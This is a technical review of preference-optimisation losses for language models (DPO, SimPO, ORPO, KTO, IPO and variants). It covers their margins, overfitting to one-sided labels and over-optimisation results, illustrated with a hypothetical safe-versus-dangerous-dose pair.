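DPO measures change from the reference model, so its gradient can shrink on a pair that the policy still ranks wrongly. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* calls this premature satisfaction. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

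SimPO, or simple preference optimisation, uses that average directly. With |y| for the number of tokens in response y, its loss on a pair is

−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ).

SimPO needs only preference pairs. Omitting the reference model cut training time by about 20% in Meng and colleagues' tests. They recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a margin γ of 0.5 to 1.5.

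γ only shifts DPO's curve to the right, so a pair keeps a high weight for longer. It does not set a stopping point, as δ does in SLiC-HF. At γ = 1, the weight is 0.73 when the two responses have the same score, 0.50 when the chosen one leads by 1, and 0.05 when it leads by 4. Pairs A and B get the same γ, so they have the same weight at any given lead.

Because the loss averages log-probability over tokens, even a modest lead requires a large difference in likelihood between whole responses. At β = 2, a lead of 1 means that the average log-probability per token is 0.5 higher for the chosen response. If both responses are 200 tokens long, the chosen one must be e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the rejected one. Averaging also dilutes an error confined to a few tokens. If one wrong unit of measurement makes an answer dangerous, the gradient on that token is ten times as large in a 20-token answer as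 in a 200-token answer with the same weight, although the danger to the reader is the same.

Meng and colleagues varied the margin γ. Raising it increased the share of unseen pairs that the model ranked correctly, but the quality of its responses first rose and then fell. Removing the margin lowered the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, from 21.5% to 16.8% in one set-up and from 32.1% to 30.9% in another. One fixed margin can therefore help on average, but they didn't test whether the same margin suits every pair.

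ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimisation, also omits the reference model, and merges preference training with supervised fine-tuning. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) developed it in *ORPO* after fine-tuning a small model only on chosen responses. The rejected responses became more likely as well, since imitating a good answer also teaches the model the topic and style that it shares with a worse one. ORPO adds a penalty for this. If P(y) is the response's average probability per token (the geometric mean), its odds are P(y) / (1 − P(y)), and the loss is

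−log P(y_w) − λ log σ(log (odds(y_w) / odds(y_l))).

The second term has no target margin. Its weight is 1 / (1 + odds ratio), which approaches zero as the odds of the chosen response rise relative to those of the rejected one. Hong and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 to 0.25, which makes this term much weaker than the supervised one. For example, if P is 0.6 for the chosen response and 0.5 for the rejected one, the odds ratio is 1.5. At λ = 0.1, the supervised term then pushes the chosen response up about ten times as hard as the preference term does, and the preference term pushes the rejected response down even more weakly.

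ORPO therefore mainly trains the model to imitate the preferred answer in both example pairs. That is reasonable for pair B. In pair A, the safe and dangerous answers may share almost every word, so imitating the safe answer also makes much of the dangerous one more likely, and only the weaker odds-ratio term penalises the wrong dose.

### A guard on the chosen response

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024 to stop the chosen response from becoming less likely while DPO's margin grows. As *Rethinking DPO* (2025) sets it out, the loss on a pair is

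−log σ(r_w − r_l − λ · max(0, −r_w)),

where r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. It takes the same data as DPO. While the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model, r_w is zero or more, the extra term vanishes and the loss is DPO's. If the chosen response falls below that level, the loss rises and training pushes it back up, with 1 + λ times the force that it applies to the rejected response.

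Suppose r_w is −0.1 and r_l is −2.1. The margin is 2, so DPO's loss is only 0.127, even though at β = 0.1 the chosen response has lost almost two thirds of its original probability. The loss rises to 0.201 with λ = 5 and to 3.049 with λ = 50. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) reports that Pal and colleagues used λ values from 5 to 500, so the penalty can be weak or very strong.

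*Rethinking DPO* objects that the penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen response's probability is close to zero, though the example suggests that this depends on λ. The paper also objects that the loss is still lowest when the rejected response has a probability of zero, which is true for any λ. DPO-Positive therefore has no target margin and never stops lowering the rejected response's probability. A developer may want this for the dangerous dose, but DPO-Positive does the same to the clumsy wording. The penalty also protects the chosen answers in both pairs equally.

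### Single responses marked good or bad

KTO does not require pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Each training example is a prompt, one response and a mark of desirable or undesirable. If r is the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and under the reference model, the loss is

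λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] for a desirable response, and
λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] for an undesirable one.

The reference point z₀ is an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model. To limit computation, the training program matches each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios and replaces a negative average with zero. Making a desirable response more likely lowers the loss only if its log-ratio rises by more than z₀ does.

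KTO has no target margin, and the weight it gives an example's gradient shrinks as u = β(r − z₀) moves away from 0 in either direction. This weight is proportional to σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which is 0.25 at u = 0 and 0.018 at u = ±4. By contrast, DPO's weight is close to its maximum of 1 when the margin is −4. Ethayarajh and colleagues see KTO's behaviour as an advantage, because an example that the policy strongly contradicts may be mislabelled. They acknowledge that KTO could also ignore examples that are hard to learn but necessary. A dangerous answer that has become much more likely during training would be one such example.

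How KTO treats pairs A and B depends on where the marks come from. In most of their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues split existing preference pairs and marked every chosen response desirable and every rejected one undesirable, an assumption they call naive. The clumsy but correct answer in pair B therefore gets the same mark as the dangerous one in pair A.

If people marked each answer separately, they might approve both answers in pair B and reject only the dangerous dose in pair A. KTO would then push the two answers in pair A apart and treat those in pair B alike. Separate marks can therefore record whether the worse response is acceptable at all, which pairwise labels do not. But each mark is binary, so a mildly unhelpful answer and a lethal one may both be marked undesirable.

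The weights λ_D and λ_U apply to whole classes, not to individual responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving undesirable examples more total weight when avoiding harm matters most, as in reducing toxicity. For data with ratings, the simplest approach they suggest is to weight extreme scores more heavily. They leave the design of losses specifically for scores to future work.

### The losses side by side

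The table describes the standard version of each loss with one label per pair. For KTO, it assumes that people mark the responses separately.

| Loss | Training data | Target margin | When the push ends | Pairs A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairs | none | never, but it fades | same push at the same margin |
| SLiC-HF | pairs and texts to imitate | δ = 1, in log-probability | at δ, for the hinge term | hinge stops when the better answer is 2.7 times as likely |
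| IPO | pairs | implicit margin of 1/2 | at 1/2, then it reverses | same target, too high for B and too low for A |
| SimPO | pairs | γ, usually 0.5 to 1.5 | never, but it fades past γ | same γ, with errors diluted in long answers |
| ORPO | pairs | none | never, but the preference term fades | mainly imitates both better answers |
| DPO-Positive | pairs | none | never, but it fades | as DPO, with a floor under both better answers |
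| KTO | single responses, each marked good or bad | none | never, but it fades in both directions | can separate them if raters accept both answers in B |

### How the losses compare in experiments

Papers that introduce a loss usually report that it beats the others. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that replacing DPO with KTO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the GSM8K maths problems from 40.0% to 53.5%, while ORPO scored 36.5%. Meng and colleagues tested chat instead of maths, and found that SimPO did best and KTO did worse than DPO. The figures below are their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the AI judge's preference for long answers. The "base" models first went through supervised fine-tuning on public data, and the "instruct" models were ready-made chat models.

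| Loss | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 26.9 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO leads consistently here, but the order of the other methods depends on the benchmark. SLiC-HF, KTO and ORPO all beat DPO on Arena-Hard with the Mistral instruct model, and IPO beat DPO on the same benchmark with the Llama base model.

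Fairer comparisons find smaller differences. Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with six choices of f and a range of values of β, and judged the results with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. The losses reached similar peak performance at similar distances from the reference model. Squared error did best with a β of about 1, while most of the others needed about 10, so a test at a single β would have favoured some losses over others.

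Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight losses from the same supervised starting point in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, searching at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. On Reddit summaries, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the win rates were 91.2% for DPO, 91.4% for IPO, 91.6% for SimPO and 90.2% for ORPO. On chat with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ORPO did best overall. With Mistral 7B, IPO led on AlpacaEval 2 and SimPO led on Arena-Hard. IPO had trailed DPO with both Mistral models in Meng and colleagues' test, so much of the earlier ranking may have come from tuning and implementation.

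ORPO's result also came from a modified version. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the supervised term into a separate earlier stage and added a β. In a related test without the β, moving the supervised term raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 14.8% to 24.1%. DPO scored 23.4%. They did not test SLiC-HF, KTO or DPO-Positive.

These chat and summarisation scores are win rates, so two losses with the same score could still differ on the pairs that matter most, as DPO and cardinal DPO did in Whitfill and Slocum's experiment.

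Gorbatovski and colleagues found the clearest difference between losses that compare the two responses and losses that score each one separately. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the four comparing losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) beat the four others on every chat measure, which would happen by chance once in 70 times. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B, but not clearly with a 3-billion-parameter model. Their explanation is that separate scoring keeps raising chosen responses and lowering rejected ones even in pairs the model already ranks correctly, which uses up capacity needed for harder pairs. KTO also scores responses separately, but its updates shrink on examples the model has already learned, so the result may not apply to it.

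## Why one-sided labels lead to overfitting

When judges disagree about a pair, the DPO loss is lowest at a finite implicit margin. If every label favours the same response, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however far the policy moves. Azar and colleagues showed that β then no longer keeps the policy near the reference model. Most preference pairs have only one label, so they are one-sided even when the two responses are almost equally good.

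### From agreement to a probability of zero

If every judge prefers the first of two responses, the obvious estimate of the choice probability is 1. The Bradley-Terry formula gives that probability only when the reward gap is infinite. The first lemma of *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* states that the margin that minimises the loss is infinite when the choice probability is 1.

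The best policy multiplies the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by e^(gap/β), so at β = 100 a gap of 4 raises that ratio by only 4%. But an infinite gap divided by any finite β is still infinite, so the rejected response gets a probability of 0.

The KL penalty can't prevent this because it stays finite even when the policy assigns a response zero probability. If the reference model assigns each of two responses a probability of 0.5, a policy that always produces the first has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69. At β = 100 the penalty is 69, which outweighs any ordinary reward gap but not an infinite one.

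Judges may all agree by chance even when the true choice probability is well below 1. Azar and colleagues give the example of a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. A single label is always unanimous. At this probability, three labels all favour the better response 51% of the time, and ten labels do so 11% of the time. When all the labels favour the better response, the optimal policy under DPO never gives the other one, although one judge in five would choose it.

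Some public datasets have one pair and one label for each prompt, so the preference in every pair looks unanimous. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) show in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that the policy that minimises the DPO loss on such data doesn't depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β.

Azar and colleagues trace the overfitting to the log-odds, which rise steeply as a probability approaches 1. Raising a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.2 to the log-odds, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3. DPO and RLHF therefore reward a tiny increase near certainty about as much as a large increase from an even split.

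### Labels that point the wrong way

A single label on pair B favours the worse wording 40% of the time, and DPO fits a wrong label as strongly as a correct one. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts like pair B, each with one label, and the policy can fit every pair separately. About 599 labels will favour the better wording and 401 the worse. At the optimum, the policy always gives the wording that the label favours, so it gives the better wording about 60% of the time overall. With the true reward gap of 0.4 and β = 0.1, the best policy would give the better wording 98% of the time on every prompt.

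Of 1,000 prompts like pair A, about 18 would have labels favouring the dangerous dose. The policy would then recommend that dose every time on those 18 prompts, whereas the best policy for the true gap would almost never recommend it.

### Experiments with a few actions

Azar and colleagues checked their argument on bandit problems, where there is no prompt and the policy chooses among a few actions. In the simplest one, judges always prefer the first of two actions, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. DPO's optimum gives the first action a probability of 1 at every β. IPO's optimum gives it σ(0.5/β), which approaches 0.5 as β grows.

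The difference arises because IPO replaces the log-odds with the choice probability, which can't exceed 1. It scores each action by its chance of beating an action drawn at random from the data. The first action always beats the second and counts as beating itself half the time, so it scores 3/4, while the second scores 1/4. Dividing the gap of 1/2 by β gives the formula.

The next problem had three actions, a, b and c, and one comparison of each pair, with a beating both b and c, and b beating c. The researchers gave each action its own parameter and trained for 18,000 steps, repeating each run with ten random seeds. At every β they tried, DPO learned to always choose a. IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large. The table gives the probability of the best action at the exact optimum of each loss, when the reference model gives all actions equal probability.

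| β | DPO, two or three actions | IPO, two actions | IPO, three actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.964 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.622 | 0.448 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.512 | 0.345 |

Azar and colleagues also report that DPO drove the probability of an action with no wins, c, to 0 at every β, while IPO kept it closer to the reference model when β was larger. The dataset printed in the paper can't produce this result, because it contains only a over b and b over a. The judges never compared c with anything, so neither loss pushes its score up or down. The dataset is probably misprinted, since the claim is correct for an action that loses once and never wins. If the data also included a over c, DPO's optimum would divide the probability equally between a and b and give c none. IPO's optimum would give c 23% at β = 1 and 0.3% at β = 0.1.

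Azar and colleagues expect responses that never win a comparison to be much more common in real data than responses that beat all others. If each response appears in only one pair, half of all responses never win.

They also tried four actions with fixed choice probabilities. Action 4 beat each of the others 75% of the time. Action 1 beat action 2 99% of the time but lost to actions 3 and 4 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, they report, IPO favoured action 4 and DPO favoured action 1, and they attribute DPO's result to the 99% figure. But this result can't be DPO's exact optimum if all pairs are equally common, because a Bradley-Terry fit then ranks actions by their average share of wins, which is 75% for action 4 and about 50% for action 1. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the simpler ones.

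### What a separate reward model changes

RLHF fits its reward model to the same labels with the same loss, so a perfect fit to unanimous labels would also require infinite rewards. Azar and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy whenever the Bradley-Terry loss has a finite minimum, even if judges don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. They argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, discouraging extreme scores, so it underfits the labels. The reward gaps then stay finite, and β can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. If the reward model learns a gap of 5 for a unanimous pair whose responses start out equally likely, the optimal policy gives the rejected response a 0.7% share of the pair's probability at β = 1 and 27% at β = 5.

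Stopping DPO at an implicit margin of 5 would give the same policies. But in RLHF the developer can fix the reward gap before choosing β, while in DPO the policy's probabilities determine the margin, and changing β also changes how quickly the margin grows.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, rely on the same advantage. They train the policy to match the gaps between a reward model's scores instead of the raw labels. Finite scores imply choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so this removes the infinite target. The gaps can still be wrong, because a reward model that has learned a reversed label will favour the worse answer.

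### An optimum that avoids the good answers

The bandit problems have so few actions that probability taken from a losing action must go to one that the judges preferred. In a language model, it can go to any of a vast number of other responses. Fisch and colleagues study a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, and a policy with a separate parameter for each response. They prove that a policy minimises the DPO loss when the total probability of the rejected responses approaches 0 and every chosen response keeps some probability above 0. That probability can be arbitrarily small, so the policy may almost never produce the chosen responses and instead produce text that no judge has seen.

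Suppose the reference model gives the two doses in pair A equal probability, and β is 0.1. One policy gives the safe dose 99.9% of the time and the dangerous dose 0.1%. Its implicit margin is 0.69 and its loss is 0.41. Another policy gives the safe dose 0.1% of the time, the dangerous dose once in a trillion responses, and irrelevant text otherwise. Its margin is 2.07 and its loss is 0.12. The second policy is useless, but it has the lower loss because the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two doses.

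The theorem shows that such policies are among the optima, but not that training will find them, because policies that almost always give the chosen responses are optima too. Fisch and colleagues therefore also analyse gradient descent on a very simple model that scores each word and ignores word order. They prove that each step lowers an upper bound on the chosen response's probability. They also prove that probability mass moves towards text made up only of the words that most distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one.

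Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four equally likely tokens, "take", "5", "mg" and "g". The chosen response is "take 5 mg" and the rejected one is "take 5 g". Only the last token differs, so training raises the score of "mg" and lowers that of "g" by the same amount. When each score has moved by 3, the chosen response is about 400 times as likely as the rejected one. But the probability of the chosen response has fallen from 1.6% to 0.2%, and the model now writes "mg mg mg" 75% of the time. Researchers call a fall in the chosen response's probability during training likelihood displacement.

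Real language models account for word order and context, so they won't necessarily fail this way. The example shows how the loss can keep falling while the policy gets worse, and why nearly identical responses are especially risky.

### Stopping before the optimum

Developers usually train for only a few passes over the data, so the policy never reaches these limits. Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early can reduce overfitting. To see what β does in the meantime, consider one pair on its own, with gradient descent acting directly on the log of the chosen-to-rejected ratio. DPO pushes that log-ratio up at a rate of β · σ(−m), where m is the implicit margin. Since m is β times the change in the log-ratio, it grows at a rate of β² · σ(−m). After training time T, which is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, the margin satisfies

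m + e^m = 1 + β²T.

The table gives the rejected response's probability if the two responses start at 50% each and are the only ones possible.

| Training time T | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 39% | 39% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 28% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.01% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | 0.0001% | 14% |

With β = 10, the policy moves away from the reference model so slowly that a developer could wrongly conclude it has stabilised. Fisch and colleagues also note that β can change how fast training approaches the extreme solution, but not where it ends up. At the start of training, the smallest β moves the policy least, although a small β is meant to let it move more. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that β multiplies the gradient as well as the log-ratio, so a smaller β also makes the updates smaller. The table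 assumes plain gradient descent, and the timing would differ with optimisers that rescale each update, such as Adam.

Choosing when to stop training is also hard. In the word-score model of Fisch and colleagues, the chosen response loses probability soonest when the two responses are similar. Stopping early enough to prevent this may leave the policy undertrained on pairs whose responses differ more.

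The loss on held-out pairs does not identify the best time to stop training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) found that stopping DPO when this loss was lowest produced a worse model than training for longer. Win rates kept improving after the held-out loss began to rise, and fell only later.

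Stopping early also weakens the theoretical case for DPO. Hu and colleagues prove that when training can reach only some policies, minimising the DPO loss need not give the same policy as the RLHF objective, even with the true rewards. They tested this on a problem with three responses by adding the same penalty on large values to both objectives. The two policies matched without the penalty and differed more as it grew. Early stopping may still produce a good model, but β no longer has its original meaning as the weight on KL divergence.

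### Pairs that share parameters

Another objection is that a real network doesn't have separate parameters for each response. If it learns one rule about wording from many pairs like B, their conflicting labels act like several labels on a single pair, and no one label can push the margin to infinity.

Sharing parameters across pairs limits the margin only if the network doesn't learn the pairs individually. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts has over 100,000 parameters for each prompt, enough to memorise the labels. In a model whose log-ratios are linear in its parameters, the DPO loss has no minimum at finite parameter values if some setting of the parameters ranks every training pair as labelled. Sharing also doesn't limit the margin when judges agree about a trivial fault, such as a spelling mistake.

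Sharing parameters can even do harm. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives an example with three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Making response 1 more likely therefore makes response 2, the best one, less likely.

Suppose almost all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, and β is 2. The true reward gap between them is 1, and DPO matches it by raising θ to 0.5. This lowers the probability of response 2 from 33% to 19% and the average reward from 1 to 0.88. Given the true rewards, the RLHF objective would lower θ to about −0.33, raising the average reward to 1.13.

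This failure comes from misspecification, meaning that no setting of θ can represent the true rewards, rather than from overfitting. It happens even with unlimited labels drawn from an accurate Bradley-Terry model, where the judges disagree in the right proportions and every margin is finite. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* separates this source of error from two others, too little data and preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. A larger network can reduce misspecification of the policy, but it also makes individual labels easier to memorise.

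The 2025 paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the training set. These numbers can account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't represent. A penalty restricts them to adjustments that would not affect what RLHF learns for small changes to the policy. In the example, this means the adjustments for responses 1 and 2 must be equal. Adding 1.5 to both makes the adjusted rewards match all three true gaps at θ = −0.25. The policy then favours response 2, and the average reward rises to 1.09.

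The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The original model answered 25.4% correctly. After training, the scores were 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO, 32.6% with DPO-Positive and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself, AuxDPO scored 52.0% and DPO scored 46.6%. These gains are large, but they were measured on exam-style questions rather than open-ended responses. AuxDPO also keeps DPO's logistic loss, so the loss still has no finite optimum when a model can fit every one-sided label.

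### Relying on agreement between policies

Barla and colleagues address over-optimisation, where optimising a policy for an imperfect training signal lowers its true quality. Their method, PEPO, splits the dataset into separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. To limit memory use, the policies share one frozen language model and differ only in small sets of added weights. PEPO then bases each response's probability on the lowest that any policy assigns it, rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, which means a response is likely only if it is likely under every policy.

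This gives some protection against the drift towards unseen text that Fisch and colleagues describe. If one policy gives a strange response a probability of 60% and two others give it 1%, PEPO uses 1%. It offers less protection against a reversed label. Suppose such a label on pair B leads one policy to give the better wording 1% of the time and the clumsy wording 99%, while two others stay at 50% for each. The lowest values are 1% and 50%, so after rescaling, the clumsy wording still has a probability of 98%. (This leaves out the offsets that PEPO uses to put the policies on a common scale.)

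Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO can match any policy whose responses the dataset covers well, and that the error shrinks as the dataset grows. The corresponding guarantees for DPO require the dataset to cover every possible policy's responses well, including bad ones. Earlier methods with similar protection, such as χ²PO and DPO combined with supervised fine-tuning, require the probabilities that the model that generated the data assigned to its responses. Developers often lack these, for example when GPT-4 wrote some of the responses, as in UltraFeedback.

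The proof covers only a finite table of prompts and responses. Ignoring smaller factors, its bound on the error is proportional to

√(C · e^R · X · A² / N),

where C measures how poorly the data covers the target policy, R is the largest possible reward, X and A are the numbers of prompts and responses, and N is the number of pairs. Since A is astronomically large for text, the bound doesn't explain PEPO's performance on language models. The proof also caps every implicit margin at 2R, which rules out infinite margins from the outset. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), another cautious variant of DPO, likewise assumes finite log-ratios.

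In tests on language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs (passes over the data) and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and then levelled off if it used enough policies. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO's win rate was 76.1%, compared with 70.7% for χ²PO and 69.7% for DPO with supervised fine-tuning, each measured at its best epoch. With Mistral 7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%.

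Using too many policies hurt the 7-billion-parameter models because each policy had less data to learn from. PEPO also generates text more slowly than DPO, and its output comes from a combination of policies instead of a single model, so it isn't suitable as an intermediate stage of training.

### Bounded targets and measured strength

IPO prevents infinite margins, but it sets the same target for every pair. At β = 0.1, a model trained to the IPO optimum on a single reversed label for pair B produces the clumsy wording 99.3% of the time, hardly better than DPO's 100%. Raising β to 1 reduces this to 62%, but a correct label on pair A then produces the safe dose only 62% of the time, leaving a 38% chance of the dangerous one.

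Hu and colleagues prove a more general limit for a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. If the reference model already matches people's preferences on some prompts but does badly on others, then under mild assumptions about the labels, any loss in this family that improves the policy where the reference model does badly must make it worse where the reference model does well. This happens because these losses regularise all prompts in the same way. Hu and colleagues confirm the result on a small problem with one prompt of each kind. Their alternative loss, TYPO, fits the policy's own probability ratios to people's choices and adds a separate penalty for moving away from the reference model. On the same problem, TYPO improves the policy on the prompt the reference model handles badly without making it worse on the other.

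Because IPO's target is fixed, new evidence can move a margin in the wrong direction. Fisch and colleagues consider three responses where the second beats the first and the third beats the second. IPO gives the third response an implicit margin of 1 over the first, since each step contributes 1/2. If a judge also compares the first and third directly and prefers the third, the margin falls to 2/3. The new label supports the existing order, but its target of 1/2 is below the existing margin of 1, so fitting it reduces the margin.

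Measured preference strength can set a different target for each pair, as in Whitfill and Slocum's cardinal DPO. If strength is used only as a weight, a strong preference counts for more in the loss, but the loss still has no finite optimum when the labels are unanimous. The table compares DPO, IPO and cardinal DPO at β = 1, with one label per pair and answers that start out equally likely. The cardinal DPO results assume that raters report the true gaps of 4 and 0.4, even when they choose the wrong answer.

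| Label | Probability of the better answer under DPO | Under IPO | Under cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, correct | 100% | 62% | 98% |
| Pair B, correct | 100% | 62% | 60% |
| Pair B, reversed | 0% | 38% | 40% |

IPO limits the damage from the reversed label about as well as cardinal DPO does, without requiring a measure of preference strength. IPO does worse only on pair A, where the danger justifies a much larger change. Cardinal DPO's advantage there depends on accurate ratings. If a rater judged the dangerous dose only slightly worse and rated the gap 0.4, cardinal DPO would leave it a 40% chance, slightly more than IPO does.

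## What experiments show about overfitting and weak pairs

In theory, DPO pushes the two responses in a pair apart without limit when every label favours the same one, but in practice training stops long before that. Experiments show that models can soon learn to separate nearly all their training pairs, and that quality often falls if training moves them too far from the reference model. It is less certain that quality falls because DPO treats weak and strong preferences alike, since few studies vary the share of weak pairs and their results for chat models conflict.

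### How closely models fit the training pairs

When Tunstall and colleagues trained the chat model Zephyr on UltraFeedback in 2023, it reached perfect accuracy on the training pairs after one epoch of DPO. They called this strong overfitting, but further training still improved the model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 6.64 before DPO, 7.00 after one epoch and 7.34 as the final model, trained for three epochs. Its win rates on AlpacaEval, the forerunner of AlpacaEval 2, were 85.7%, 86.1% and 90.6% at the same stages.

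Longer DPO training did make the model worse if the supervised fine-tuning before it had lasted more than one epoch. The benchmarks may also have missed some harm. GPT-4 scored both the training data and the test answers, so a model that had learned GPT-4's quirks would have scored well. Tunstall and colleagues did not consider safety, and an average over ordinary chat questions reveals little about rare, dangerous answers.

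*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the Zephyr result. It reports ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models it examined scored below 60%. Zephyr scored 42% on validation pairs from AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens, to adjust for response length, raised its score to 54%.

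The training library that Tunstall and colleagues used counts a pair as correct when its implicit margin is positive, even if the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability. A model can therefore score 100% on its training pairs by this measure, but much less when a pair counts as correct only if the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues also tracked how GPT-2, the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia and Llama 2 7B ranked response pairs as they trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. When Pythia's loss on held-out pairs was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Training had mostly widened the margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

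They prove a result that explains why. Let c be the log of the ratio between the rejected response's probability and the chosen one's under the reference model. The policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on it falls to

−log σ(βc)

or lower. Suppose both responses are 200 tokens long and the reference model's average log-probability per token is 0.25 higher for the rejected one. Then c is 50, and at β = 0.1 the loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.007 before the order changes. By then the pair's weight in the gradient has also dropped from 0.5 to 0.007, so the last part of the correction is extremely slow.

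Even the best policy can rank a pair wrongly when the preference is weak. For a slight preference such as the better wording in pair B, the best policy at β = 0.1 multiplies the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's by about 55. If the reference model were 100 times as likely to produce the clumsy wording, the best policy would still be more likely to produce it. Chen, Malladi and colleagues allowed for this by using the split in raters' votes to calculate the ranking accuracy of a perfectly trained policy. For Zephyr, the median across a range of β values was 99%. This is probably somewhat too high, because they treated unanimous votes as near-certain preferences, but weak preferences can hardly explain a shortfall of 57 points.

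### When further training lowers quality

Researchers first measured over-optimisation in systems with a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used one reward model as a stand-in for human judges and trained a second on its labels. As the researchers optimised responses for the second model, the first model's scores eventually fell. DPO has no separate reward model, so it wasn't obvious that the same decline would occur.

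In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. When the constraint keeping the policy close to the reference model was weak, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after only a quarter of an epoch.

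They fitted the win rates with the curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reward scores:

R(d) = d · (a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The constants a and b are fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), after which moving further from the reference model lowers the predicted win rate. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence supports a rise and fall more than this particular formula.

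The smallest model drifted furthest from the reference model at a given setting and began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO kept the policy closer to the reference model than DPO or SLiC did, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This fits what Azar and colleagues predicted, that a finite target for the margin restrains the policy. But IPO didn't prevent over-optimisation in smaller models, so unlimited margins can't be the whole cause.

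Part of the problem may be that models learn the easiest features of the preferred responses. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that a response's length predicted its implicit reward much better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. Adding a penalty for length changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate but did not stop the decline, so the models must have been exploiting other features too.

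Developers can't reliably detect the decline from training statistics. In these experiments, the loss and the share of pairs with a positive margin had little relationship with the win rate at a given model size. Chen, Malladi and colleagues saw Pythia's win rate fall while its loss on held-out pairs was still improving, so stopping training when that loss is lowest can be too late.

The Pythia experiments are now mainly of historical interest because those models were small and weak even for 2024, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues saw similar trends in the newer Gemma 2 2B. Zephyr peaked later than Pythia, performing best after three epochs of DPO.

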